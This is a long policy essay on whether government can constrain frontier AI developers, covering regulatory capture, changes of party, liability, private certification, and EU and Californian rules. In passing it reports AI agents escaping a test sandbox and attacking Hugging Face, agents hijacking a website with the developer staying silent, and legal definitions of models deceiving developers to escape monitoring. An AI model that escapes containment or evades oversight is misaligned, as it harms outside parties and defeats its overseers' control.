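# Can government regulation constrain advanced AI? Regulatory capture, changes of party and oversight that both parties neglect

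## What do regulation, capture and political control mean?

Regulation is the control of private conduct through rules that a public authority makes and enforces. Ordinary law, such as the law of fraud or negligence, mostly works after the event, when a victim sues or a prosecutor brings a case. Regulation usually adds an agency, a standing public body that writes detailed rules for one kind of activity, checks whether companies follow them and penalises those that do not. Governments regulate banks, medicines and aircraft this way. Many people now want governments to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they think no other institution has the authority to bind these companies. How far a law could bind them depends a good deal on what happens after it passes, including who directs the agency.

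### From statute to courtroom

Suppose Congress passes a statute with a single requirement, that frontier developers report every serious AI incident to a federal agency within 72 hours. This hypothetical duty closely resembles one in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022 and provides for companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report serious hacks within 72 hours.

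Congress must first decide how much to specify itself. It could define "serious" in the statute, for example as a death or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or it could leave the definition to the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that Congress delegates largely because agencies have technical expertise, and that more precise statutes leave agencies less room to make their own policy. Congress left the agency plenty of room in the cyber law. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), the agency's final rule will determine which companies must report, how bad an incident must be, how to report it and when the duty begins.

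The agency then turns the sentence into a rule. It publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone (typically for at least 30 days), and publishes a final version with its reasons and its answers to the comments. A valid rule binds companies as firmly as a statute does. Before publication, most agencies must also send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that examines costs and benefits and checks that the rule fits the president's policy preferences. The agency has a lot of discretion at this stage. For example, it decides whether a near miss counts as an incident and whether a company that adapts another firm's model counts as a developer, though OIRA can object.

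The cyber rule has spent years at this stage. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published its draft in April 2024 and missed a statutory deadline of October 2025. The law firm Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) recounts that the agency then aimed for May 2026, citing the volume of comments, and that a lapse in its parent department's funding delayed public meetings, which eventually drew more than 1,200 participants. The agency also missed a September target. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that the final rule reached OIRA on October 1 and was still there on November 11. No company yet owed a report under the statute, which had passed four years and eight months earlier.

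Once a rule is in force, the agency has to find out whether developers obey it, but the companies exercise discretion first. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) points out that under the proposed cyber rule, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and that whether the incident is "substantial" is a judgement on the facts. If an AI developer's engineers record an event as odd test behaviour, the reporting period never starts. The agency also has discretion, because it chooses which companies to inspect, how often, and which records to demand. Legal powers help. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026), a security executive expects the power to issue subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence, to make the cyber agency a meaningful enforcer.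 But the agency also needs staff who can understand the records it receives.

If inspectors discover that a developer hid an incident, the agency may warn the developer, fine it, sue it, settle or do nothing. This freedom to choose which violations to investigate and punish is called enforcement discretion. Every agency needs some discretion because none can pursue every violation, but it also means that companies can break a rule that is still in force and face no penalty. An agency can also use its discretion to punish some companies unfairly. In *Law Proofing the Future*, an article sceptical of laws written for particular technologies, Dickinson (2026) lists biased enforcement among the hidden drawbacks of such laws.

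The developer can challenge the rule or the fine in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges can strike down agency action that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right or skips a required procedure. They can also order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. Judges use their own judgement to decide whether the agency's reading of "serious" fits the statute. But courts do not review decisions that the law leaves to the agency's discretion, and US judges usually treat a choice not to enforce as one of those, so a member of the public who thinks the agency should have fined a developer generally has no remedy.

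### Who steers a US agency

Political control means elected officials steering an agency through appointments, removals, budgets, staffing, orders and the review of rules. Voters influence agencies mainly through this control. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes delegation as a principal–agent problem, in which Congress gives power to an agency that it cannot fully monitor and whose staff are not elected.

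The president has the quickest means of controlling an agency. He nominates agency heads, subject to the Senate's consent, can usually dismiss them, and reviews rules through OIRA. Agency heads and their close deputies are political appointees and usually leave with the president who chose them. The career officials below them are hired on merit and normally stay from one administration to the next. In the imaginary case, career officials would draft the rule, read the incident reports and inspect the developers. An appointee would sign the rule and decide whether to bring a case.

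Congress has stronger powers, but they are harder to use. *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Stiff, 2023) groups them under four headings: an agency's structure, the authority it receives, the procedures it must follow and its funding. Using any of these powers normally requires a new statute, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Funding is the bluntest of the four. Congress could leave the reporting duty in law but forbid the agency to spend money enforcing it. Committees can hold hearings and summon witnesses without passing legislation, but these mostly work by persuasion.

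Congress also used to limit presidents' control over some regulators by creating independent agencies, whose heads a president could remove only for causes listed in statute, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects that presidents will also be able to dismiss the heads of dozens of similar agencies at will.

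The US federal government, US states and the European Union all regulate AI. States such as California and New York pass their own laws and enforce them through officials whom the president cannot dismiss. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models.

Federal law can displace the law of US states, which is called preemption. If a federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, California could still require them within 24 if the federal rule were a floor, which states may exceed, but not if it were a ceiling. Sometimes a federal agency can preempt state law without a new vote in Congress. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the example of federal banking regulators who, in the 1990s and early 2000s, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks.

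### Capture, reversal and tolerance

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as regulation repeatedly turning away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. For example, frontier developers might lobby the agency to count an incident as "serious" only after a confirmed death. If the agency agreed, near misses would go unreported year after year.

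That would probably be weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be but still better than none. The agency would at least hear about the deaths. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would. The reporting duty might become strong capture if developers also won immunity from lawsuits over any incident they reported, so that victims lost the right to sue and got only incident reports in return. In a later chapter of the book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

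Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. They think anyone alleging it should offer an account of the public interest that others could disprove, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards industry, and evidence that industry's own efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that companies gained isn't enough, because they might have gained by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may cause them to miss real cases, but think the trade-off is worthwhile because people currently see capture far too readily.

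The public interest is the hard part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested one way to do it, which is to take the purpose of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and ask whether industry has moved policy away from that purpose. This works well enough for the reporting duty, because one can compare the agency's definition of "serious" with what Congress wanted to learn. It works less well if developers shaped the statute itself, or if their lobbying is the reason no statute exists.

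A change of party can reverse regulation without any lobbying. A new president who promised lighter regulation might appoint an agency head who withdraws the incident rule and drops the open cases. The next administration could equally make the rule stricter and demand reports of trivial faults. Voters may have wanted either change, which gives a reversal a democratic legitimacy that capture lacks. A reversal is still a failure if the aim is to bind powerful companies for many years, because a developer that expects the rule to be gone after the next election has good reason to wait rather than comply.

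Bipartisan tolerance is the failure of both major parties, each while in power, to correct a known abuse or regulatory failure. Suppose the statute exempts incidents in work for the military and intelligence agencies, and government auditors find that the exemption hides several serious incidents. A Democratic administration reads the audit and keeps the exemption, and the Republican administration after it does the same.

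| Failure | Who benefits? | Does an election cure it? | How would an observer recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The regulated industry, or its largest firms | Not reliably: the industry can court either party | Policy moves away from its public purpose, and records show that industry pushed for the move and made a difference |
| Reversal by a change of party | The winning party and its supporters, who may or may not include the industry | An election causes it, and a later one may undo it | Policy turns soon after power changes hands, through new appointees, orders and abandoned cases |
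| Bipartisan tolerance | Whoever profits from the abuse, including officials who find it convenient | No, if voters can choose only between the two parties that allow it | Officials knew of the problem, and each party had the power to correct it and left it alone |

Real cases will not always fit a single category. Companies can help pay for the campaign that elects a deregulating president, which looks like both capture and reversal. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elections is less likely to count as capture, because voters have sanctioned it. That seems right for high-salience issues, meaning those that voters follow closely, but the argument is weaker for something like the definition of a reportable AI incident, which decides hardly anybody's vote. Tolerance is also ambiguous, because industry may have won over both parties, or a bad rule may survive simply because the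 American system, with its two chambers and presidential veto, makes any rule hard to change.

The record on the late cyber rule doesn't establish capture, a reversal after a change of party, or neglect by both parties. Commenters asked for lighter burdens and the agency said publicly that it was considering their requests, which could suggest capture. The delay also ran from the Biden administration into Trump's second term, which could suggest a reversal or a shared lack of urgency. But the agency also had many comments to read and a funding lapse to wait out, and these could explain the delay too.

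### What is unusual about frontier AI

The most obvious difference is the number of organisations covered. Mondaq reports that the cyber agency estimated its proposal would cover about 316,000, whereas an AI incident rule limited to the frontier would cover a handful of companies. An agency could get to know each of them, which should make inspection easier, but it would also hear constantly from the same few companies. Dickinson draws on an old argument that a small group with a great deal at stake organises more readily than a large public in which each person has little to lose.

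Those companies also hold most of the expertise, because they built and run the models and employ many of the people who could say whether an alarming log entry matters. Dickinson argues that agencies cannot gather the detailed, shifting knowledge needed to write good technology rules, and that large technology firms are likely to shape the rules meant for them. He would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm, and let judges adapt it case by case. His objection is serious for many kinds of rule, but it has less force against a duty to report incidents, which is meant to give agencies knowledge they lack. A court would also need much the same facts to decide a negligence claim.

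Rulemaking can also be too slow for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after the cyber-reporting statute became law. By November 2026, AI had been transformed, and the rule under that statute was still waiting for approval. If an AI rule took as long, its definitions would be written for models that developers had already retired. Dickinson notes that agencies facing slow and legally risky rulemaking tend to issue informal guidance instead. Guidance is faster, but agencies can issue it without public comment, and the next administration can usually withdraw it just as easily.

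Finally, government is a customer of AI developers. National Law Review observed in May 2026 that federal contracts were already turning AI policy into enforceable obligations, so officials can impose requirements through purchasing without a new statute. The same article described a possible executive order that would restrict companies' efforts to block government use of their models. A government that relies on a developer wants both safe conduct and continued supply. If an agency were deciding whether to penalise that developer for hiding an incident, other departments that depend on its products might ask the agency to be lenient.

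## Why is government thought to be the main check on powerful AI?

People who want government to bind frontier developers usually reason in four steps. Powerful AI can hurt people who never chose to use it. A developer that slows down to protect them falls behind its rivals. A developer can also withdraw any promise it makes voluntarily. Only government can make all the rivals slow down together. Critics disagree about which step is wrong, though they tend to accept the first.

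### The four premises

The clearest recent case of harm to outsiders came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. Because it falls on people outside the business, the business has too little reason to avoid it.

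Amodei (2026), the chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, treats the attack as a warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He concedes that the damage was minimal, but fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test. Both objections are fair, but the premise doesn't depend on the forecast. Even Ball (2025), a prominent opponent of a central AI regulator, says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the costs they impose on others.

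The premise about competition appears in Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research, yet each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both like to spend six months on safety, provided the other does too. Each would fall behind if it waited while its rival carried on, and would gain a lead if it carried on while its rival waited. So both carry on, even though both would prefer a joint delay.

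Frontier AI may not fit this pattern exactly. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the result of a two-player race depends on the gap in capabilities, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these factors, both players pause, both race, the leader pauses while the other races, or both want to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. Government could help most in the last case, by guaranteeing to each player that the other will pause. If both would rather race, government would have to overrule them for the sake of everyone else, which is harder.

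Companies do sometimes slow down on their own. In a November post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Competition therefore makes restraint harder, but not impossible. Still, six weeks is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

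A company can rewrite its own promises without outside approval, whereas repealing a law takes a legislature. The best evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By September OpenAI was also arguing that promises were not enough. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

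Amodei supplies the fourth premise in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. He calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow the pace, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature to the employees' statement that he would like the companies to start on an agreement among themselves before the US government gets involved. But an agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal. Holland & Knight warns that it could look like a pact to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. So even a voluntary slowdown would probably need government help.

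The US government has shown that it can hold back several companies at once. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government's power is much weaker abroad. It can't order a Chinese developer to wait, which is why the employees asked it to support an international effort.

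### Why would companies ask for regulation?

Much of this evidence comes from companies with a lot of money at stake, and its quality varies. Anthropic's revision of its policy is the strongest because it is an action rather than a statement. A company that had built its reputation on caution weakened a promise when keeping it threatened its position. Self-interest explains the decision well, as the premise predicts.

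The employees' statement is weaker support for regulation than its long list of names suggests. It asks for tools that could slow AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to use them yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree. One Google employee thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so the statement doesn't show staff opposing management. The claim that nobody can slow down alone is also convenient for executives, because it excuses their own companies for carrying on.

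In July, OpenAI's response to the employees put the need to slow down "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Six weeks later, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory testing standards, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reports before the December adjournment. It had previously opposed similar requirements. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, recalls that OpenAI lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and incident reports from frontier developers, and that he vetoed it. OpenAI attributes its change of mind to a recent jump in capabilities. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public after a summer of embarrassing incidents, and it risked little by asking for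 a law while the president opposed one.

Amodei's motives have attracted the most suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow, and Il Foglio suspects him of trying to raise his rivals' costs. They may be right. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to keep them from writing the rules, but it doesn't refute the argument for having rules, because an industry can want regulation for selfish reasons and the regulation can still serve the public. Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation* gives the example of American aviation in the 1920s, when fatal accidents were routine and airline leaders decided that flying would never reach its commercial potential without federal oversight. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. Karpf himself agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can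 produce a race to the bottom, and he thinks regulation can change them, but he disagrees about who should set the terms.

### Could anything else do the job?

Liability suits are the obvious alternative because they need no new agency. Tort law, the law of wrongful injury, already makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause. Ball thinks it suits certain AI accidents well. If a model escaped from an OpenAI test and defrauded strangers, he says, OpenAI could and likely should face liability. The prospect of paying probably makes developers more careful about injuries victims can prove.

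Liability is less effective against secret or enormous harms. The Business Times reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Victims who don't know whose agents attacked them can't sue. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so liability for a disaster costing ten times its assets deters it no more than liability for one that would just bankrupt it. Ball adds that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, and that by most estimates only about half of the compensation reaches victims. Liability also depends partly on government, since judges decide the suits and legislatures can widen the right to sue or abolish it.

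Insurers might act as private inspectors. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can charge careless developers more, demand precautions or refuse cover, any of which could stop a careless project that depends on insurance. But insurers have to be able to estimate the risk. In the 1980s, Ball recounts, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to buy it at all. The federal government eventually had to create a separate compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Insurers know much less about the losses frontier AI could cause than they knew about losses from aircraft. Companies also buy liability cover mainly because courts can make them pay damages or because a law requires it, so they have less reason to buy it when the law is weak.

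Amodei calls for legislation, but he also has some faith in the market. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to win recruits and sometimes customers. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice brought them to Anthropic, and says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and the newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in. thezvi also thinks the "top" in this race is still woefully inadequate.

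Customers can punish a company when its product fails them, but they can't do this with a model that nobody sells. The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, was an unreleased research model. Investors have reason to ask about unreleased models, since an accident could ruin the company, but they also want growth. Karpf observes that Anthropic was preparing its share offering while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors also depend on disclosure, and the law determines much of what a listed company must disclose.

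Employees know far more than customers do. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that without effective government oversight of these companies, they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The Hill reported that they complained of confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking. Staff can expose a cover-up, and could halt a project if enough of them acted together. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spread widely and added to public alarm. But employees at one company can't stop another, and they will lose leverage if AI takes over more of their work. They also need legal protection from retaliation, which SB 1047 would have provided.

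Public opinion can shame a company into changing its policy, at least while people are paying attention. OpenAI endorsed bills it had once lobbied against only after its agents had made the news. But the public can react only to what it finds out, and it cannot inspect a training run. Public opinion gets most of its force from elections, where it works by influencing government, so it is hardly a substitute for government. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that a candidate for Senate majority leader was promising mandatory independent evaluations and developer liability.

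### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball offers the most developed alternative. He believes that frontier AI needs governing and doubts that one government agency should do it.

Ball's political argument starts with regulatory capture, which he thinks can happen without corruption, through ordinary contact between officials and better-informed companies. He worries more about lobbying by groups outside the AI industry. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and other well-organised groups, and a general-purpose AI regulator would give them all a single place to lobby. They might persuade it to require, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work. Ball accepts that these groups are entitled to defend their interests, but he thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and that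 creating an agency makes it too easy to present a political choice as a technical one.

He then asks why government should be the only supplier of regulation: "how many goods of similar societal value do we entrust to a monopoly?" If a sole regulator is slow or mistaken, nobody can turn to a better one.

He also sees practical problems. An AI regulator would itself need to use advanced AI, and government agencies are usually late to adopt new technology. Congress might underfund the regulator even if both parties supported it. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often had bipartisan support, but the bureau was underfunded and used outdated computer systems. Developers might also withhold sensitive information from an agency that could use it against them. Ball does acknowledge that government can recruit experts,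 as the British and American AI safety institutes did by most accounts.

He proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, in place of an agency. Joining would be voluntary. A private body would check that each developer that joined met a heightened standard of care. The standard would cover the whole company and its research practices as well as individual models. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and government would oversee them to prevent a race to the bottom.

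The reward makes sense because of a problem Ball sees in tort law. A fraudster's victims can't sue the telephone company, and electricity suppliers aren't liable when customers misuse electricity. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so a court would struggle to decide which misuses a developer could have foreseen. Developers might take much more care to escape that uncertainty.

The funding argument is probably his best, since it rests on a real agency that did much the same kind of work. His fear of a chokepoint is a weaker objection to an agency that only collects incident reports than to one that can stop a model from being sold. Anthropic wants the second kind of agency. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company's June framework would let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks.

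But Ball's scheme depends on government at every stage. Congress or the US states would have to pass the liability shield, officials would have to decide which bodies to authorise, and someone in government would need enough expertise to notice when a certifier had become too lenient. Interest groups could lobby those officials too, and Ball admits that competition between private bodies would solve these problems only imperfectly. The scheme also works only if developers fear lawsuits. A reckless developer that didn't fear them could stay out, even though it would be the one that most needed inspecting.

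A California law of September 2026, SB 813, takes a small step towards outside certification. It requires an agency to set criteria for designating independent evaluators, but doesn't by itself oblige any developer to hire one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). Purely private arrangements have a more basic weakness, because an evaluator paid by a developer has a strong reason to keep that developer happy. Anthropic has voluntarily invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, and The American Conservative reports that it is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

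### What if government is the danger?

Ball mostly fears that a regulator would be slow, poor or open to lobbying. Even a government that regulates AI well could misuse it. It has police and armed forces, and it can punish a supplier that refuses to help.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, and nearly a thousand of their own employees signed a letter urging them to refuse it too. The case fits the argument that competition between companies makes government regulation necessary, since the company that showed restraint stood to lose business to its rivals, but here the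 government was pushing for fewer restrictions.

Davidson and colleagues point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has so far needed the help of many people, some of whom may refuse. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their consent. On this view, a law that concentrates control of the best models in the executive branch might reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk of tyranny.

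The tools of regulation can be dangerous too. Ball objects that a proposal to build monitoring into AI chips to detect malicious uses would, at worst, let government watch all the computing done on them. Fortune wrote that officials imposed the restrictions of summer 2026 "with few rules or transparency". An administration able to hold back a model this way could favour one company or punish another.

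None of this is a good reason to leave companies unregulated. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic without an AI safety agency, and the administration used existing export controls to restrict its models. The executive branch would have both powers even without a new regulator. Davidson and colleagues want more government oversight of AI projects, because a company's leaders could build systems with secret loyalties too, along with limits on how government uses AI. They also recommend that government buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

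The objection does affect how legislators should write the law. A power to block models is much safer if officials must follow a published procedure, give reasons and defend the decision in court. According to Hot Air, Amodei's November proposals would subject the blocking power to a defined administrative process. The law also has to preserve some private checks, including a company's freedom to refuse certain military and police work and its employees' freedom to speak publicly about it.

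### How much of the argument survives?

Only government can lawfully make an unwilling developer wait while its rivals wait too, so it is still necessary for that task. Most of the other checks also get their force from courts and statutes. It doesn't follow that a single federal agency must run everything. US states can compel developers within their own jurisdictions, and certifiers like Ball's could do most of the inspections if a law made certification compulsory. Other people, such as employees, outside evaluators and victims, will probably discover many of the problems.

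It makes more sense for a government to keep only its drastic powers, such as blocking a model, as a last resort, and to begin collecting information early. Lawsuits and public anger mostly follow an injury. A government that waited for them to fail before it hired inspectors and demanded records would have no inspectors or records when it needed them.

Government is clearly not a sufficient check on powerful AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as wise but very slow. In September he told companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Governments may also be unable to verify compliance with a limit once they have agreed on it. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles covered by Cold War arms treaties, but a data centre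 where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

Governments can also decline to act. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how the heads of the leading American developers backed a slowdown in September, but both Trump and the Chinese leadership rejected it. Congress will have Democratic majorities from January 2027, but Trump can veto any bill it passes, as McQue notes in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*.

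## What can governments make AI developers do today?

Governments already have considerable legal power over frontier developers, but they have used little of it. The European Commission can demand a developer's documents, examine its models, fine it and order a model off the EU market. California can make developers publish safety plans and report some accidents. The US federal government has no statute written for frontier models, so it relies on consumer protection law and export controls. National Law Review described the White House's AI policy framework of March 2026 as a four-page document that imposes no obligations.

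The most important statute, the EU's AI Act, covers general-purpose AI models and puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act will put similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

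| Lever | Main law | Whom it binds | In force | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | AI Act; SB 53 | Developers of general-purpose models; frontier developers | EU: August 2025, enforceable from August 2026. California: January 2026 | The Commission has questioned more than 30 companies |
| Incident reports | AI Act; SB 53; RAISE Act | Developers of the most capable models | As above; New York from January 2027 | Companies have sent reports to the Commission |
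| Outside audit | EU code of practice | Companies that sign the code | August 2025 | The Commission has asked how companies use outside testers |
| Fines | AI Act; SB 53 | As for disclosure | EU: August 2026. California: January 2026 | No known fine on a frontier developer |
| Corrective orders | AI Act; older consumer and nuisance law | Model developers; businesses in general | EU: August 2026. Older law: long-standing | California has asked a court for one |
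| Market bans | AI Act | Model developers; sellers of prohibited systems | Models: August 2026. "Nudification" systems: December 2026 | No known withdrawal of a frontier model |
| Control of chips | US export control law | Chip makers, exporters and foreign buyers | October 2022 for advanced AI chips | In regular use |

### Disclosure and incident reports

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

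California's law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But the developer may weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state could therefore punish a company that quietly broke a pledge to pause, but not one that dropped the pledge and published the change and its justification on time.

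*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an accusation of the first kind. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so. If the group is right, OpenAI broke the law by failing to keep its own promise. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the accusation has no legal effect unless he takes it up.

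The EU requires more documents. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a developer must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone for another year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

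The European Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal questions. One asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate details of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but Mätzler, who represents some of the companies concerned, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a company simply for refusing to answer, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

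Incident reporting is more demanding than disclosure because it requires companies to reveal their failures. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The AI Act requires developers to report without undue delay, and the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

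The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but, as far as is known, injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the break-in to California. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has asked for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach outsiders' security.

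A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview with Portuguese journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She adds in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Requiring companies to report incidents is therefore of limited use unless they must also monitor their agents.

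### Outside audits

Virkkunen told the same journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models and to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but its text doesn't require the testers to come from outside. The code of practice does call for independent evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed the code, according to Arab48. A company that hasn't signed may use other means to show that it complies with the Act.

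SB 53 is weaker still, since it only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. At the federal level, National Law Review reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers.

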